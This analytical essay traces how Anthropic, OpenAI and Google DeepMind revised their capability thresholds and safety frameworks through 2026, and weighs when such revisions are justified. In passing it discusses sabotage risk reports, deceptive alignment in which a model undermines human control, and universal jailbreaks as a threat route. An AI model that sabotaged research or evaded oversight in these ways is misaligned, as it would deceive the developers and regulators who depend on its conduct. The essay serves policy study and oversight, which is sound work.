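- Some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
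- The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. Its policy set the level at tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and it described the new autonomy tasks as a better measure of that level. By its account, it changed only the test. The missing techniques are more troubling because their absence, like a poor harness, can make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic disclosed the gap and thought it unlikely to have hidden much capability.

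### The two revisions of 2025

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy split the AI research threshold in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined progress from more computing and better methods. Anthropic split the threshold to clarify which abilities would require safeguards beyond ASL-3. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

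Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It dropped this promise while all its models were still running under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), arguing that capability thresholds do not fall into neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 14 May 2025, changed one footnote about what ASL-3 security had to withstand. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders, meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections for the first time later that month.

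Anthropic based its case for the change on the threats involved. In the weapons scenario behind ASL-3, large numbers of people use an unguarded model. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards on any question, than through theft. It also thought that few employees could steal a model, and that the dangers of automated research came mostly from the AI system acting inside the company. An outsider can assess these arguments without knowing how any model scored. But the change did reduce what Anthropic had to have in place when the standard took effect.

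### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

If the model had crossed the threshold, the policy would have required Anthropic to write an affirmative case about misalignment, identifying the most pressing risks from models that pursue goals their developers did not intend and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 with the determination. Anthropic therefore did something close to what the policy would have required,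 without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold. This made the determination, which Anthropic admitted was partly subjective, less important.

Outside reviewers could examine some of the reasoning. The evaluation organisation METR received an unredacted version of the sabotage report and published its review in March (METR, 2026). By then, Anthropic had issued a broader risk report, which also argued that the danger of Opus 4.6 automating research was limited. In May, METR published a review of that report's section on automated research and said it expected Anthropic to update the public version (METR, 2026).

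### The rewrite of February 2026

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

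Anthropic still firmly commits to delaying development, but in narrower circumstances. If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it commits to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it commits to delay until its own measures match theirs.

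The new version also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are not binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. In some circumstances, Anthropic must let outside experts read a report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment.

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a post published the same day. It said that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for very capable models. It cited RAND, a research organisation, which judged that the highest standard of security for model weights is not currently possible. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

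Anthropic gave biology as an example of ambiguous evidence about risk. By early 2026, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either, because knowing biology is not the same as being able to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials end.

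The current policy's threshold for automating research is much higher than AI R&D-4, which covered only entry-level work. One way to meet it is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. But the point at which the policy requires an argument about misalignment did not rise with it, because that requirement has a separate threshold. This threshold covers models that companies rely on heavily and give wide access to, and it applies as soon as such a model could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences.

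### What counts as doubling the pace of progress

The other way to meet the research threshold is for automation to bring about a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. In version 3.0 this meant compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, version 3.1 settled on the pace of improvement. Its definition works as follows, if a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing and a threefold improvement in algorithms:

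> A normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress
> Double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress in one year
> Double the rate for algorithms only: 3 × 9 = 27-fold, or one and a half normal years

The third line shows why the choice of meaning matters. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress while computing grew as before, overall progress would be only one and a half times as fast. Doubling researchers' productivity might speed up progress even less because, as Anthropic notes, doubling research inputs does not necessarily double the results. Version 3.1 therefore uses the meaning that is harder to satisfy.

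Anthropic wrote on its updates page that neither of the revision's two main changes significantly altered the substance of the policy. In the policy's changelog, it called the changes mostly clarifications but said that revising the research threshold involved "some substantive changes" to match its underlying intent.

Version 3.4, of 8 July 2026, clarified another point in the same sentence. To meet the threshold, AI progress must now be twice as fast as it would have been without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace Anthropic observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. If AI's help only keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its former pace, that meets the first condition but not the second. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that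 the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

As in April, Anthropic chose the reading that is harder to satisfy. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. If slowdowns elsewhere keep cancelling out AI's contribution, there may be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. Anthropic conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

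The July revision also changed who can check the reasoning. Anthropic previously had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, but it must disclose every redaction in the public version. In April, version 3.2 had already given the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, the power to request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers.

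### The chemical and biological threshold

Version 3.3, of 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now meets it if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing such weapons. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes, and asks whether the model would let this team design, make and deploy a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 without recruiting a world-leading specialist. With only the best models of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred such specialists.

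The new threshold is not clearly stricter or looser than that of March 2025, which concerned substantial help to a state's weapons programme. It covers groups smaller than states, which makes it easier to meet, but it requires that the model can replace a specialist through the whole process, which is much more than substantial help. It is also easier to picture, and experts could judge a model against it with less argument about what "substantially" means.

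Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 two weeks after the revision. It had presumably tested the model by then. The revision may or may not have affected how Anthropic classified the model, and the timing is weak evidence either way. If a company launches an important model every two months, a revision made on a random day has nearly a one in four chance of falling in the two weeks before a launch.

### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

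Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has separate sections on how the research and weapons thresholds changed. It covers models up to 15 July, a week after the latest definition of acceleration took effect. Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold, and was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had access to a private version of the report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

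A separate METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on internal data and interviews. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Because the range extends well to either side of two, the estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless concluded from the report and the policy together that it had. Readers can't easily check her judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

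Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe its position in filings to the US securities regulator. Zinner compares these filings. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, in the documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

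These statements are compatible. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so the company can meet the threshold before any single model does. Counting expected progress makes the policy more cautious, because progress can be measured only after the research that produced it. It also makes the determination harder to check. Anthropic has not specified which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

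The determination revealed another gap in the policy's wording. The rules on external review and the promises to delay development depend on whether a *model* is "highly capable", which the policy defines as crossing the research threshold. Anthropic announced that its expected rate of progress had crossed that threshold, so it is unclear whether any particular model counts as highly capable. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

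### Tests that run out before the thresholds are settled

These thresholds are hard to judge partly because there are too few tests. The ai.rud.is blog post on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated. Such tests can still confirm that a model is capable, but they can't show how far it is from being able to do the whole job.

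METR has had the same trouble with its time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, it changed its pool of tasks (METR, 2026). It considered the new pool an improvement, but acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks and that the change slightly altered what it was estimating. After the change, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth in time horizons from about 10-fold a year to about 17-fold.

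The pace of progress on this measure therefore rose by about 22%, even though the models had not changed. Anthropic's threshold uses a different measure of capability, but a change of that size would matter a great deal in a dispute over whether a factor is 1.97 or 2.

In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models ran out of hard tasks. Correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. One would expect this difference, because when a model succeeds at nearly every task, its estimated time horizon depends on a few of the hardest ones and on assumptions about tasks nobody has tried.

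METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November. Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks, on which the best public models reached the 27 hours mentioned earlier. At that doubling rate, they would reach 108 hours in just over seven months. A skilled person would need nearly three working weeks to attempt one task of that length, and METR would need several people and many tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human times for the longer tasks as estimates.

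METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised by the results.

Models that can't design evaluations are unlikely to be able to replace Anthropic's whole research staff, because designing them is ordinary work for an AI research team. This fits Anthropic's view that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing its staff. But models could meet the acceleration part of Anthropic's threshold, doubling the pace of progress, by doing the checkable work very quickly while people supplied the judgement. Poor results on judgement are therefore much weaker evidence that this part is out of reach. Tests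 of judgement are also harder to repeat for every new model because they rely on human scorers, who are slow and can disagree.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta, in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It could deploy a model only if the model rated medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if it rated high or below.

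In April 2025, OpenAI issued a second version of its Preparedness Framework with two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI presented the removal of the lower levels as a simplification, since they had not required safeguards.

OpenAI also changed the areas its framework covers. It kept cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, and added AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons, and several kinds of autonomy, to a list of topics for further research. It removed persuasion, planning to address it through usage rules and misuse investigations. The removal did not lift any restriction on the models OpenAI had already rated medium for persuasion, including o1, because that rating allowed deployment.

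The second version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Part of Anthropic's reasoning in 2026 was similar, but Anthropic built its new policy around the idea, whereas OpenAI had made it an exception. OpenAI released o3 the day after publishing this version and found that the model did not reach High in any of the three areas.

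### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels and tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. In February 2025 the company recommended a security level for each threshold, matched to the damage a stolen model could do. It also added an approach to deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model deliberately undermines human control.

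The third version of DeepMind's framework, published in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed a similar category from its own framework five months earlier. DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its advanced thresholds for AI research, and made its definitions more precise to identify the most serious threats. It had already reported that a Gemini 2.5 model triggered an early-warning alert for cyberattacks without reaching the threshold itself.

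DeepMind has thresholds for both the automation and the acceleration of AI research. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. FutureSearch put the chance that DeepMind will report crossing either one by late 2027 at about 30%. This doesn't necessarily mean that DeepMind's research is behind Anthropic's, because DeepMind was assessing one model, while Anthropic's determination in November was about the future. When Anthropic assessed a single model, Mythos 5.2, it also found that the model had not met its threshold.

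### The changes side by side

In the table, "stricter" means that a policy covers or requires more, and "looser" means that it covers or requires less. "Clearer" means that the company specified what an existing threshold meant. The last column records only whether the company had, or very probably had, relevant test results when it published the change. Developers test their models all the time, so they nearly always have some results, and this doesn't show that the results led to the change.

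| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason | Relevant results already known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic turns its self-replication threshold into a checkpoint | Looser | The ability does not call for ASL-3 at that level | Yes, for models up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic adds an AI research threshold | Stricter | AI development could outpace efforts to assess its risks | Yes, for the same models |
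| Oct 2024 | Anthropic replaces named tests with an affirmative case | Looser on method, possibly stricter on proof | The best tests change too often to fix in advance | Yes, and it had already replaced some tasks |
| Feb 2025 | DeepMind adds security levels and an approach to deceptive alignment | Stricter | Security should match the harm a stolen model could do | Yes, for earlier Gemini models |
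| Mar 2025 | Anthropic splits the AI research threshold and adds one for state weapons programmes | Clearer and stricter | To show which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Yes, for models still under ASL-2 |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion, adds self-improvement and reduces four levels to two | Mixed | To focus on severe harms and simplify the levels | Yes, including medium ratings for persuasion |
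| Apr 2025 | OpenAI allows adjustments if a competitor lacks safeguards | Looser | The overall risk depends on other developers too | Not tied to a test result |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security | Looser | The main threats do not depend on insiders stealing a model | Very probably; ASL-3 began that month |
| Sept 2025 | DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and wider internal reviews | Stricter | New research on manipulation and loss of control | Yes, including an early-warning alert for cyberattacks |
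| Feb 2026 | Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry | Looser on commitments, stricter on reporting | Ambiguous thresholds, slow governments and safeguards that need joint action | Yes, including the Opus 4.6 determination |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic defines doubling as the pace of AI progress | Clearer, on the harder reading | Readers found two meanings in the text | Yes, for Opus 4.6 |
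| May 2026 | Anthropic revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Clearer; otherwise mixed | To track the threat more closely | Very probably; Fable 5 launched two weeks later |
| July 2026 | Anthropic requires progress to be faster than before, not just faster than without AI | Clearer, on the harder reading | To capture the start of recursive self-improvement | Very probably; the next Risk Report covered models up to a week later |

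## When a safety threshold may be changed

A developer that publishes a capability threshold claims that models with a certain ability are dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and promises to have those safeguards ready when a model reaches that level. New evidence can show that the claim was wrong. But employees, regulators and competitors may have acted on the promise, and a good reason for breaking it doesn't undo their losses. The argument over Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is largely about how much those losses should count.

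### Karnofsky's case for revisable policies

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies with METR in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. He gives three aims for the first policies. A company that had publicly promised certain safeguards would be embarrassed not to have them ready, so its staff would work harder on them. Governments could later turn the practices that worked into law. The thresholds would also help people agree on when AI had become dangerous. Karnofsky denies ever expecting one company to stop while the others carried on, and the early proposals included an escape clause for that situation.

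He considers the first aim a partial success. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons. This required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without the policy. He sees some success with the third aim too, because developers acknowledged greater risks as their models did better on tests, and Anthropic published more about those risks. Anthropic is more negative. It says the thresholds did little to create agreement, because ambiguous test results gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

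The higher thresholds caused more trouble because people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached those thresholds. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. He thinks a company that paused alone without proof of the danger would look alarmist, and that some of its competitors would welcome the opportunity.

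The prospect of a pause also put pressure on the people judging the tests to find that models were below these lines, since declaring that a model had crossed one could have done Anthropic great damage. Karnofsky felt this pressure, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, lists this perverse incentive among the main justifications for the rewrite.

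Version 3.0 therefore replaced some fixed triggers with public goals that Anthropic thought it could reach, and with risk reports whose conclusions have milder consequences. Karnofsky accepts that revising a policy should take some effort, but he wants people to judge each revision on its merits and not assume that a company has done wrong whenever it loosens a rule.

Later events give his argument about incentives some support. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold, which would have had far heavier consequences under the old policy. However, it was also selling shares and had to describe its position accurately to the securities regulator, so the milder consequences may not be why it made the announcement. The milder consequences also mean that the announcement obliges Anthropic to do less.

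### The charge that Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) is glad that Anthropic announced the change openly, but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as recalling more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees told him that the policy bound them like Ulysses to the mast. In one public exchange, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them.

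Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, objects that a commitment is useful only if people can rely on it in unfavourable circumstances. He argues that Anthropic and its staff used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. If he is right, a revision in 2026 cannot undo the harm, because people acted on the policy years earlier.

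Mowshowitz also doubts that goals can replace commitments, because goals are "weak precommitment devices". The old policy was enforced by the anger people would feel if Anthropic broke it, and he complains that Karnofsky treats this anger as another reason to have no commitments. Chris Painter of METR worries about "frog-boiling", in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm.

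Some critics had predicted all this. Eliezer Yudkowsky had called the policy empty, while Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that it would one day force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on Hubinger's forecast, and its price had fallen to about zero by April 2026. A predictivist would now give more weight to the sceptics' forecasts of how companies will treat their next promises. But the lack of a pause is weaker evidence for the sceptics than the rewriting of the policy, because a policy that leads a company to prepare its safeguards on time never forces a pause, and Anthropic did have its ASL-3 safeguards ready.

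Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to obey the old policy. Habryka calls it "obviously unworkable" and thinks it would have been a mistake to pause merely because the policy required it. He believes that Anthropic should never have published it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its promises. He and Karnofsky agree that Anthropic had to drop the old policy, but disagree about what it owes for doing so.

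Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, concedes that the company's early statements made its commitments sound more ironclad than was sensible, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. He also defends the voluntary policies as a trial for regulation, arguing that it was better to find out before a legislature wrote such thresholds into law that setting them years ahead works badly. That is a good reason to have run the trial, but it doesn't excuse telling potential recruits that the commitments were binding.

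Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards, and they had never thought the company was likely to pause. If Anthropic had retained the promise to pause and then used its escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing comparable reports.

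### Time inconsistency

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a sensible plan can fail even if the planner's aims never change. Suppose a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. If people build houses anyway, the government will want to protect the houses. Builders foresee this and ignore the announcement. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because it is best at the start but not when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments could often do better by following fixed rules than by choosing the best action each time.

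A promise to pause at a capability threshold can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer gains 10 units of value in trust and good recruits by making the promise, and there is a one in five chance that a model will reach the threshold before the safeguards are ready. If that happens, the developer would lose 30 units by pausing, or 12 units in damaged reputation by rewriting the policy.

> Value of making the promise and keeping it: 10 − (0.2 × 30) = 4
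> Value of making the promise and rewriting it if it binds: 10 − (0.2 × 12) = 7.6

The developer gains by making the promise, and gains more if it rewrites the promise whenever it would have to pause. Once outsiders work this out, they stop trusting the promise and the initial benefit of 10 disappears. The promise restrains the developer only if the penalty for rewriting it is greater than 30. Public anger can raise that penalty, which is why Mowshowitz doesn't want people to treat revisions as routine. Legal sanctions and an outside veto can also raise it.

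Kydland and Prescott's government had the right plan and was tempted to abandon it, whereas Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's old plan was wrong from the start. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the reason for a revision would have persuaded the developer before any model came near the threshold. The RAND report's judgement that the strongest security is not currently possible passes this test. Competition is a weaker reason by this test, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. The political climate did become less favourable, but Karnofsky himself says this was not recent news by 2026.

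Anthropic says it chose to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels, which was better than waiting until it had to pause. But Karnofsky reports that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years, so they could already see roughly what they would have to give up to keep the promise.

### Changing the test and changing the danger

A capability threshold usually combines a danger, a test and a response. The danger might be that a small team could make a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 without recruiting a world-leading specialist. The test might be a set of biology questions, and the response might be a set of safeguards.

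If a developer replaces the questions with a laboratory trial, outsiders can still judge the change against the original danger. They can check whether people who get good answers from the model also succeed in the laboratory, and whether the trial catches models that the questions missed. If the developer instead decides that small teams no longer count, it needs an argument about who could cause harm and how, which a model's scores can't provide. Replacing a poor proxy test is therefore much easier to justify than redefining the danger.

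For AI research, Version 3.0 changed which danger the thresholds cover, because it dropped the lower one, which was for automating entry-level work. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had promised to explain, once a model crossed that threshold, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic now promises, at a separate threshold for sabotage, to describe its models' capabilities and how it monitors them. A company can describe a risk thoroughly without showing that it is acceptable. Anthropic may be right that the serious danger does not begin with automating entry-level work, but the difficulty of ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold is not evidence for this.

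A precise test may be a poor measure of danger. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Developers can calculate it precisely, which would leave little room for dispute over whether a model had crossed a limit. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a model could become much better at AI research while its pretraining loss stayed the same. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed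 basis for a limit.

At the other extreme, a draft bill by Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The bill defines the danger clearly, but someone still has to decide how to tell in advance whether a model poses it. A policy needs both a definition of the danger and a test for it, and the definition should be harder to change than the test.

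### When weaker evidence justifies removing safeguards

Suppose a better test makes a developer less confident that its model has a dangerous capability. Whether the developer should remove the safeguards depends on the new probability, p, that the capability is present, and on the losses the safeguards cause and prevent. Suppose they cause a loss of 1 and would prevent a loss of 50 if the capability is present.

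> Safeguards are worth having if p × 50 is greater than 1
> That is, if p is greater than 1 ÷ 50, or 2%

In the earlier Bayesian example, a failure on a variant of the test lowered the observer's probability from 38% to 9%. The same fall in the probability of a dangerous capability would not justify removing these safeguards, because at 9% their expected benefit is still 4.5, more than four times their cost. The developer would need evidence that brought the probability below 2%. A flaw in a test may be enough to win an argument about AGI but far too little evidence for removing the safeguards.

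The answer can change with other figures.

| Case | Cost | Loss prevented | Break-even probability | Worth it at 38%? | Worth it at 9%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 50 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards prevent only a fifth of the loss | 1 | 10 | 10% | Yes | No |
| The response is a long pause | 10 | 50 | 20% | Yes | No |
| The developer counts only a tenth of the loss | 1 | 5 | 20% | Yes | No |

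Karnofsky's argument belongs in the second and third rows. If competitors release equally capable models without safeguards, one company's safeguards prevent a smaller share of the harm, and a pause sets the company back much more than a filter on dangerous questions does. His argument is therefore much stronger against a promise to pause unilaterally than against ordinary safeguards. Anthropic's choices fit this distinction. It gave up the implied promise to pause but kept its ASL-3 protections, whose burden it had considered reasonable when it introduced them.

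The last row shows a conflict of interest. A developer pays the whole cost of its safeguards but would bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe. Even an honest developer that weighs its own costs and benefits correctly could therefore remove a safeguard that everyone else would want to keep. Liability for harm would reduce this conflict, and so would giving outsiders a say in the decision.

These figures are invented, and people disagree widely about the real ones. Before running a test, a developer could still state the probability below which it would remove a particular safeguard.

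### What the law requires when a framework changes

Williams and Freund describe company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds and the criteria for updating the framework. They must review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

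SB 53 does not require anyone outside the developer to approve a change to a threshold or find the justification convincing. The developer has 30 days after the change to publish its justification, so it could loosen a threshold, release a model the following week and publish its reasons later in the month.

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signatories must give each update of their framework a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why they changed it. They must also give the EU's AI Office access to the unredacted update within five business days of confirming it, so the regulator may see details that the public does not.

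LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Code's commitments are meant to be interpreted in light of their purpose. LawAI applies this principle to incident reporting, but it should apply to frameworks too. A signatory that redefined a danger only to keep its new model below a threshold might then be in breach, even if its changelog was complete.

New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, including its approach to published frameworks and changes to them. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

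These rules make it hard to change a framework in secret, but they treat loosening and tightening alike. They also may not cover the document that people care about. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. If the law covers only that document, Anthropic could revise a threshold in its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy without a legal duty to justify the change.

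### Amodei's proposals and who sets the triggers

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed taking some of these decisions away from companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider measures to pace the frontier. The evaluators would have access similar to employees', so they could see the evidence about a threshold before the company announced its verdict, and notice if staff began to reinterpret the threshold's wording.

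Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days. The wait would apply without proof that the model was dangerous, which avoids much of the ambiguity in the old thresholds.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further proposals that affect who has final authority. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also thinks that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm it carelessly causes. A state could then set a stricter trigger than the company's own, and a court could find a company careless even though it followed the rules.

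Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow. According to Parekh, Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

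Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer of a two-week wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Two weeks is short compared with the legal wait that Amodei proposes. The form of the rule is more promising, because a company can't easily reinterpret a fixed number of days. But Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier, and since it describes the wait as an experiment, it can presumably end it.

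The delays are also a small test of the critics' forecasts. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period to its own serious detriment. Six weeks counts for something, but he probably meant more than that.

### Rules for revising a threshold

A developer could write down in advance what would justify changing a threshold, such as the discovery of test answers in the training data, new research on how attackers work, or a test on which every recent model scores near the maximum. The list would not include a model reaching the threshold. A clinical trial's protocol can similarly specify when the organisers may change the endpoint. Because nobody can foresee every problem, the developer would also need a way to handle unlisted reasons. It would be tempted to use this often, so it could require more outside scrutiny for those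 cases.

After changing a test, the developer could score its next models on both the old test and the new one. If the old test indicates danger and the new one doesn't, the developer would keep its safeguards until it had explained the difference. Running both tests usually takes little extra work, except when one is a slow laboratory trial. But a test that has become too easy will indicate danger for every new model, so the developer should set an end date for the old test when it introduces the new one, perhaps after two generations of models.

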